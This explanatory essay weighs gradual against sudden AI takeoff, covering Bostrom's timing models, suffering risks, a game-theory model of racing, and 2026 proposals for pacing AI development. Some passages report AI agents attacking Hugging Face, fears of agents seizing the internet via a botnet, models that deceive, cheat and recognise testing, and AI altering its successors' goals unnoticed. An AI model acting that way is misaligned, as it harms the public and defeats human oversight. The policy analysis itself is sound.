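If Shulman is right, many of the gradual scenario's middling outcomes are temporary. In the original worked example, that scenario was 50% good, 40% middling and 10% bad. Suppose a quarter of the middling outcomes turn into permanent disempowerment, and that this is as bad as the other bad outcomes. The ratio of good to bad would then fall from 5:1 to 2.5:1. That is still better than the sudden scenario's 2:1, but expected value would favour the gradual scenario only if b were above 80, up from 35 in the original example.

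If half of the gradual scenario's middling outcomes went this way, its ratio would be about 1.7 to 1, and the sudden scenario would be better on both measures. But the same could happen in the sudden scenario. If half of its middling outcomes also went this way, its ratio would also be about 1.7 to 1, and expected value would again favour the gradual scenario, though only for b above 170. The calculation also treats a comfortable life without influence as no better than extinction. Many people would disagree, and the less bad they considered such a life, the less these losses would count against gradual progress.

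## What delay costs, and how the ranking depends on values

A gradual takeoff gives people more time to prevent a disaster, but many would die before superintelligence arrived. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 60 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, everyone who died before it arrived would miss a much longer life. Taking ten years longer could therefore deprive 600 million people of that chance, even if the takeoff ended well. Whether the extra safety is worth the delay depends on how much the delay reduces the risk of disaster, and on whose interests count.

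### A slow rise and a postponed one

The harm from delay depends on when the benefits arrive, and a longer takeoff doesn't always bring them later. Suppose a gradual takeoff starts now and reaches superintelligence in ten years, while a sudden one starts seven years from now and finishes almost at once. Suppose also that during the gradual takeoff, AI prevents a steadily rising share of deaths, from none at the start to all of them at the end. Then 300 million people die during the gradual takeoff, while in the sudden scenario 420 million die before AI prevents any deaths. The gradual scenario has 120 million fewer deaths, even though superintelligence arrives three years later.

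In this example, the intermediate systems come out ahead only if they prevent more than 30% of deaths on average over the ten years, which is a lot. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates. Most people die of age-related and other medical conditions, and new treatments need long clinical trials before they reach patients around the world.

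Unlike a gradual rise, a pause also postpones the intermediate benefits. People could keep using the AI they already had but would have to wait for anything better. In the same example, a five-year pause at the start would lead to 300 million more deaths. The same pause halfway through would lead to 150 million more, because existing systems would already prevent half of all deaths.

### How much safety a year has to buy

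There are about 8 billion people, so 60 million deaths a year is 0.75% of them. Suppose superintelligence either kills everyone or prevents all later deaths, and all that matters is how many of the people now alive survive. If the risk of killing everyone is p today and will be q in a year's time, launching today saves a share 1 − p of people, and launching in a year saves 0.9925 × (1 − q). Waiting is better if:

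p − q > 0.0075 × (1 − q)

When the risk is small, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. When the risk is around 50%, about half that reduction is enough, because half of the people who die during the year would have died in the launch anyway.

About 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a bad outcome was 10% in the gradual scenario and 30% in the sudden one. If all other outcomes brought the cures, about 83% of people would survive in the gradual scenario, even with the ten-year delay, compared with 70% in the sudden one. But if only the good outcomes brought the cures, 46% of people would get them in the gradual scenario and 60% in the sudden one. So even people who care only about those now alive could prefer either scenario, depending on whether the middling outcomes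 bring the cures.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom does a similar calculation in years of life. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Others have compared it to Russian roulette, but refusing the surgery, unlike refusing to play Russian roulette, leaves the person in danger. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist (a "person-affecting" view) and sets aside more exotic questions, such as whether we live in a simulation.

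His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average. With it, they keep the death rate of a healthy young adult, about 0.07% a year, and live for about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence has a positive expected benefit for the average person if the chance of failure is below 97.1%. The limit is so high because a failed launch would take 40 years of life from that person, while a successful one would add 1,360. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

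These limits apply only if the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, and the best length of time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The annual death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is optimal. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

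| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. An early launch is better when safety progress is very fast, because people soon have most of the benefit of waiting, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits are best when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly but usefully.

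Some of these waits are probably too short, because they use a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, which is more than three times the actual rate. Bostrom gets this figure by spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly, as if everyone were equally likely to die in any year, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Using a death rate of 1%, slightly above today's to allow for an ageing population, makes the most difference when safety research is slow. If a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, his formula then gives a wait of 8.6 years instead of 8 months. If the same risk halves every year, the wait increases only from 2.6 years to 3.9.

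Other assumptions change the results less. With the same 20% risk, falling by 10% a year, the wait is 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, because the centuries they might gain count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait disappears. It becomes 1.1 years if each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. The last assumption is realistic because few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

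People in these models accept large risks even after waiting. With all three adjustments, someone who starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If the risk halves every year, they wait 3.6 years and launch at a 4% risk.

### Going fast and then stopping

Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after someone builds a system that is ready to launch. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work, and they would not yet have run out of easy problems. He considers a case in which such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. In this case, the best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk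 is 20% today, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom argues that if people could also shorten the five years it takes to build the system, they should do so in both cases. The best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

This plan would be hard to follow in either a sudden or a gradual takeoff. In a sudden takeoff, people would have to stop the system within days or weeks after it reached human level, before it improved itself beyond their control. In a gradual one, there might be no single launch to postpone. Bostrom acknowledges this possibility in a footnote but expects the same considerations to apply. The plan also depends on his assumption that researchers learn much faster from the finished system than from its predecessors. If the intermediate systems in a gradual takeoff were similar enough to the final one, researchers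 could make many of the same discoveries earlier, and there would be less reason to hurry.

Early benefits would also reduce the harm of waiting. Suppose people became confident that a new treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, because they would be no more likely to die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates. If mortality fell to its lowest level as soon as a system was ready to launch, the best pause in the 50% case above would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. However, AI short of superintelligence might instead raise death rates by making biological weapons easier to build or provoking a major war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change dramatically at that stage, they are more likely to rise, which would favour shorter pauses.

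How people pause also matters. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should or push research into the military, and a strict worldwide ban might become permanent because AI development couldn't continue anywhere. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. It could also leave a compute overhang, which is existing computing power that nobody is yet using for AI. Developers could use it all at once when the pause ended, which might turn a gradual takeoff into a sudden one. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

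### Objections to counting only life expectancy

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Replying that people are confused about their real interests would be a paternalistic argument for risking their lives. Häggström also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

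People's interests differ enough that consent is important. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so on life expectancy alone, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For someone with a 20% chance of dying within the year, the risk would have to fall by up to 20 points. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that a society that prioritizes the worst off has another reason to launch early.

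Maximising average life expectancy can also justify terrible trade-offs. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could represent the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone dies. Under the simplest model, killing 96% of people for certain would then be acceptable if it let the other 4% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, which suggests that they care about more than the average.

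A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to *Optimal timing for superintelligence* with the related point that people want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he wouldn't argue that his narrow view is the correct one. Häggström anticipated this kind of defence and finds it evasive, because Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave the one that includes future generations for later.

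Bostrom's narrow view is still worth taking seriously, because voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and the 60 million people who will die this year are real. His models show that caution has a downside. They are much less convincing as a guide to how much risk to accept, because their answer assumes that a person's remaining years are nearly all that matters to that person.

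### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom is better known for the opposite approach. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counts everyone who might ever live, including the enormous populations that could one day settle other galaxies. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites his estimate that every second of delay in colonising space loses the equivalent of 10^14 potential lives. Avoiding extinction still matters more than speed on this view, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, whereas a delay would prevent only a tiny fraction of them. In Bostrom's own later summary, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, which includes extinction and anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

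If civilisation could last a billion years, with every year equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, and a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only the survival of people now alive counts, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

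Delay has another drawback on this view, because a nuclear war or an engineered disease could wipe out humanity in the meantime. If such disasters had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and superintelligence would prevent them, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This threshold is a million times the previous one, but less than a seventh of the one for people now alive. Bostrom also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth can make long-run survival more likely even if it raises near-term risk. Societies might be advanced enough to build doomsday weapons before they are rich enough to spend much on safety, and growth would get them through that period sooner.

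Many people's values probably lie in between. If future generations together counted nine times as much as everyone now alive, and a year's delay did them no harm, the threshold would fall from 0.75 percentage points to 0.075. So even moderate concern for later generations could justify much longer waits than Bostrom's models do.

Anyone who counts all future people should therefore prefer the gradual scenario if it makes permanent disaster even slightly less likely, however long it takes. But a gradual loss of human influence could be as permanent as a sudden takeover, so it would have to count as a disaster too. The numbers also become hard to trust when the stakes are this large. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a reduction in existential risk of a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy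 that politicians might take that calculation literally, and he feels the same about the new calculation.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Some futures might be worse than no future. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They start from the common belief that individuals can suffer fates worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients surveyed considered being unable to get out of bed worse than death. A whole civilisation might also suffer a fate worse than extinction. If a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and no life as 0, a world with 4 billion happy people and 6 billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world.

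Different ethical views rank such futures differently. Classical utilitarians would accept a great deal of suffering if that were the only way to produce even more happiness. Other people think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, or that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create new happy people. They would not find the 10^14 lives per second a compelling reason to hurry, but would see the risk of creating vast numbers of miserable minds as a strong reason for caution.

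Sotala and Gloor think superintelligence could either cause or prevent suffering on this scale. It might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them, or run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings. But a superintelligence with better goals could stop people from using advanced technology for cruelty. It could also stop competition from favouring minds that are productive because they are anxious or unhappy.

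Haste could also cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that took literally the estimate of 10^14 potential lives lost per second of delay. It might run its space-colonising robots on programs that suffer, because designing painless ones would take longer.

On this view, it isn't obvious that people should stay in control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the researcher Brian Tomasik expects a rogue AI to colonise the galaxy, so human extinction wouldn't necessarily leave an empty universe. He leaves open whether such an AI would cause more suffering than people would. Magnus Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik sees a 52% chance that AI under human control would lead to less suffering, on average, than AI outside it. This figure doesn't show how large Tomasik thinks the difference would be.

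Vinding criticises the debate about AI risk for assuming that a future controlled by people would be good and any other future bad. He points to human moral failings, and to competition, which could cause suffering whether or not people were in charge. Factory farming shows how much suffering people will tolerate. According to Sotala and Gloor, people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. They also give the counterargument that people farm animals this way because it is cheap, not out of cruelty, so cheaper meat grown from cells could end the practice. Carl Shulman argues that even a slight preference for creating happiness over misery might make the total positive.

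This uncertainty could reverse the ranking of the two scenarios. For illustration, suppose people keep control in 90% of gradual takeoffs and 70% of sudden ones, and only the chance of astronomical suffering matters.

| Chance of astronomical suffering if people keep control | Chance if they lose it | Gradual scenario | Sudden scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

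In the second row, the sudden scenario is better even though people are three times as likely to lose control. Both differences are small, and someone as uncertain as Tomasik would have little reason to choose either scenario on these grounds alone.

Other differences between the scenarios would then matter more. A gradual takeoff would give societies time to agree on protections for digital minds before there were many of them. But it would probably leave more competitors, and competition is one way minds might end up miserable. A single system with good goals could prevent that misery, while one indifferent to suffering could cause it everywhere.

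Vinding doubts that most realistic pauses would clearly help, and thinks other work is more promising for reducing suffering. He suggests that if AI develops slowly, efforts to improve the future may be more likely to succeed and less likely to do accidental harm. The stakes might be just as high in a slow transition, since values could become permanently fixed then too. He claims only that the usual focus on fast scenarios needs a better argument, not that people should focus on slow ones. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce either the risk of extinction or the risk of astronomical suffering without increasing the other, because people who disagree about which outcome is worse could all support them.

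## Whether the pace can be chosen

Preferring gradual progress matters in practice only if someone can affect the speed. Nobody can decide whether self-improvement has a threshold, which is why Demski doubted that people could choose between the two futures. But companies decide when to start using a new model for AI research, and governments can limit what companies train. These decisions could lengthen a takeoff, though some might shorten it by accident.

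### Two recommendations that seem to conflict

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that people push towards a slow takeoff whenever they have a chance to influence events, and that today's safety researchers mostly prepare for a fast one. These recommendations are compatible because the first aims to make a fast takeoff less likely and the second prepares for one in case it happens anyway.

Early work makes more difference if takeoff is sudden, which is a reason to work on that scenario but not to prefer it. In the earlier example, the chance of solving alignment was 17% with little safety work and 66% with the amount a gradual takeoff might bring. A policy that moved one percentage point of probability from the sudden scenario to the gradual one would therefore raise the overall chance of success by about half a percentage point. Someone who assumed a sudden takeoff would think the policy worthless,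 because the assumption implies that it has already failed. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore accept assuming a sudden takeoff when choosing technical problems, but call it a mistake when choosing a strategy.

The assumption can also change which kind of AI looks preferable. If a fast takeoff were certain, the opacity of brain-like AI would only be a disadvantage. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people should perhaps prefer such AI, because its opacity might also make a fast takeoff less likely.

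They also worried that warnings about the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage developers to try it. Several new companies now work in this area, and Conitzer names Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Commercial rivalry might have produced these companies even if nobody had issued warnings.

### Starting sooner to go slower later

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the safest path was for takeoff to start early and proceed slowly. His argument depends on three premises: a slow takeoff is safer than a sudden one, starting sooner makes a slow takeoff more likely, and a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it. Having less time isn't good in itself, because if the takeoff were equally slow either way, extra years before it could only help.

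The advantages of intermediate systems support the claim that a slow rise is safer, but it is more doubtful that starting sooner makes the rise slower. The argument that it does rests mainly on the risk of a compute overhang. If developers had not started work on AI until 2040, they might have found enough chips to go from weak systems to superhuman ones in a single jump. Developers who start early soon use up the spare chips and have to wait for factories to make more.

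Since 2023, companies have built far more computing power for AI and have quickly put most of it to use, as the argument predicted. But the early products also attracted the customers and investors who paid for the new chips, so hurrying used up the old surplus while helping to create a much larger stock. Chips now used to answer customers' questions could later run automated researchers. They don't count as an overhang because they are already in use, but a new method could spread to them almost as fast as to idle chips.

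Another reason for starting early was that companies could coordinate more easily while only a handful of Western laboratories led the field. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, still dominate. But they compete hard. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company that holds back for a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI's own rules have allowed it to relax some safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

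The idea that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before it has good support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he now thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the reason for hurrying in 2023, that time is more useful once models are more capable, is now a reason for slowing down.

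Hurrying also leaves less time before the takeoff. Suppose it makes the takeoff start three years earlier and last three years instead of two. People then lose three years before the takeoff and gain one more year with advanced systems, which helps only if that year is worth more than the three they lost. It might be for alignment researchers, who would then know what kind of AI they face. It is less likely to be for people securing data centres or negotiating treaties, since much of that work takes years whatever the AI looks like. If a sudden takeoff comes from a threshold in self-improvement rather than from spare chips, hurrying would bring it forward without slowing it down.

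### How a pause could lead to a jump

A badly designed pause could create the overhang that an early start was supposed to avoid. Suppose a law freezes the size of the largest training run for five years, while the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year. When the law expires, developers can train a model with 32 times as much computing power as the last one. Without the law, they would have had a new model to study after each doubling.

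The extra chips could also run automated researchers. With the crowding exponent λ at 0.8, as in the earlier example, 32 times as many researchers would do 16 times as much work, or a year's research about every three weeks.

Even a short pause involves a trade-off. Suppose better chips and better algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and research stops for six months while chip production continues. When research resumes, the new chips immediately make up three months of progress. The pause has gained six months with today's models and lost three with more capable ones. It is worthwhile if a month with today's models is worth more than half a month with the more capable ones.

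These examples probably overstate the problem, because companies would order fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models. Governments could also limit chip production, which may be easier to control than software because it relies on a few factories and a fragile supply chain. Or they could lift the limit on training in stages. If they allowed one doubling every six months, developers would take two and a half years to use up a 32-fold overhang, but governments would have to enforce those stages while every company wanted to catch up. A six-week delay is much less of a problem, because a supply that doubles every year grows by only about 8% in that time.

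### A game about whether to start

At a safety event in October 2026, some people described recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started but each company or country gains by starting. Others disagreed. Conitzer examined the question with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start. A player who starts gains 1, and each start lowers both players' results by r, the expected damage. The table shows one player's result.

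| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the risks add up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. A player who cares only about that result should start if r is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each would get if neither started once r is above 1/2.

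- With r at 1/4, both players start and both are better off than if neither had.
- With r at 3/4, each player does better by starting, but both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same happens for any r between 1/2 and 1.
- With r at 3/2, starting hurts the player who starts, so neither should do it, even if the other already has.

Most people at the event would have put r well above 3/2. If they are right and the risks add up, a company should hold back without waiting for an agreement.

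The risks might not add together. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second start would then add no danger, and with r at 3/2 the game would have two equilibria, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, neither player starts, and in the other both do, because a player who stays out while the other starts gets −3/2 instead of −1/2.

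Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, since the whole house will burn down if the materials are bad. Leaving all the candles unlit seems the obvious choice, but he suggests that the neighbours might have got used to lighting tiny candles, which were safe, and kept the habit when only large ones were available. AI companies may similarly be used to pushing ahead because everyone always has.

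He thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If r is 3/2, both equilibria still exist as long as the second start adds less than two thirds as much risk as the first.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on what they expect each other to do. If the risk is the same whether one or both players start, and r is 3/2, holding back is the better choice only if the other player is less than one third likely to start. If r were 10, that threshold would rise to 90%. Strong evidence of danger could therefore help rivals hold back even if they trusted each other very little.

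A prisoner's dilemma and a game with two equilibria need different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs a penalty, and with r at 3/4, one worth more than 1/4 would be enough. With two equilibria, nobody wants to break the agreement while the others keep it, so reliable inspections might be enough. Either agreement is harder to reach if the players disagree about r. A player who thinks r is 1/4 will want to start, and if the risks from several players don't accumulate, that gives players who think r is higher a reason to follow.

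The game also treats starting as a single decision, but real companies hand each new model a little more of the work. Conitzer notes that people could make the decision clearer by defining a red line.

### What people asked for in 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter (reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about whether it was time to do so could all sign. According to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going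 rogue*, the signatories included Amodei and senior executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

By September, Amodei wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

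Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to prevent a sudden takeoff, because a company's AI can work on its successor without being released to the public.

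In November, Christiano, who had long defended the gradual view, also called for a slowdown. In lectures in Toronto (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that this number is only his opinion, because no model or comparable past event can supply one. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) adds that he sees no evidence that progress will slow on its own in the next four years.

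Paul Christiano proposes pausing progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, according to thezvi's (2026) summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His reasoning is almost the opposite of Altman's in 2023. He expects a slowdown midway through an intelligence explosion to be very damaging, partly because someone would probably steal a powerful model, or the methods for building it, while its developer waited. Companies therefore need to slow down now to make a later slowdown possible. A pause that covered only algorithms would still let chips accumulate, so governments would need a plan for ending it.

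The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median date of about 2030 for an AI that can take over AI research, but moved it to 2027 after METR's study of Anthropic. thezvi also thinks people need more time, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

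### Who refused, and who wanted more

The US government has not agreed to slow AI. President Donald Trump raised the possibility of further controls in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Alberto reports that by September he had rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, reportedly called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times said the proposal was meant to preserve American dominance. In terms of Conitzer's game, each government seems to expect the other to go ahead, and neither has said publicly that it thinks the risk outweighs the gain.

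Both governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, and a voluntary White House accord with AI companies encourages outside evaluation. These smaller measures don't slow anyone down, but they could help a later agreement by giving each side some reason to believe what the other reports.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also opposes a complete stop. He calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. Amodei hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included everyone. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it found that it could no longer build AI safely, but he doesn't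 explain how it would find out.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban would avoid the risk of a sudden takeoff for as long as it worked, but it would also give up the benefits that make delay harmful.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, fears the debate has become too broad. In a post that thezvi discusses, he distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, which has never happened, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball thinks METR found good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none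 of strong recursion, because people probably still decide what the AI works on.

Ball supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would also block AI that monitors other systems, finds security flaws or helps with alignment research. This is a useful objection to broad rules, but weak recursion isn't necessarily slow. Ball expects it could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen. If people still chose the goals while AI did most of the research, the takeoff could be sudden even without strong recursion.

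### Limits, measurements and human control

To slow strong recursion, Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that the company could still use the model for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

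A waiting period sets a minimum time for each round of AI improvement, so it matters most when rounds would otherwise be very short. Suppose AI needs ten rounds to get from human level to far beyond it, with a wait after each one.

| Time to build each model | Total with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 15 months | 19 months | 3.7 years |
| 7 days | 10 weeks | 7 months | 2.7 years |

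The faster takeoff in the table would still be sudden with Anthropic's current wait, but a 90-day wait would make it gradual. In practice a wait would have less effect, because companies could keep using the previous model for research in the meantime. They could also make many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model. The exemption for safety work is sensible but hard to police, since research on how models work often makes them more capable too.

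Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't proposed specific levels, but he prefers this approach to a cap on computing power. A cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips, but better algorithms would gradually make it ineffective. Capability limits avoid that problem but depend on tests, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

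Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay. It used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This is evidence that even a short delay can be useful when a company has problems to fix. But Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says self-regulation isn't enough.

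Reporting generation times, as Ord suggests, would not slow anyone down, but regulators would need the figures to set a sensible wait. He particularly wants them for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Doubling times are less useful for this purpose because they mix how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capability after the round / capability before it)

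If a 60-day round of improvement doubles AI's capability, the doubling time is 60 days. If the round makes AI eight times as capable, the doubling time is 20 days. A regulator who saw only the shorter doubling time might think the rounds had sped up, and might require a longer wait when the actual change was a larger gain per round. Generation times can also be hard to measure, because some improvements, such as constant changes to a model's software tools, don't come in clear rounds.

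OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of models after pretraining. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published figures for how its own models' perplexity has improved and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If all companies tested their models on the same text, regulators could compare their progress fairly directly, but they would miss improvements from reinforcement learning.

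Ball and Amodei agree most clearly on keeping people in charge of successor systems. This would address the worst case, in which AI changes its successors' goals without anyone noticing. But the rule is hard to define, because a person can approve work without understanding it. A stricter law might forbid a company to continue until its staff can explain what a new model does differently and why they expect it to be safe. This could slow a takeoff more than any fixed wait, because the pause would last as long as people needed to understand the system. It would also put a company at a greater disadvantage than any other rule if its rivals ignored it.

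All these tools depend on someone being able to check what companies do. Embedded evaluators are the most practical candidates, but thezvi says companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also suspects that an unwilling company could game required risk reports without much difficulty. An agreement between the United States and China would need the same kind of access to laboratories in both countries, and neither has offered it.
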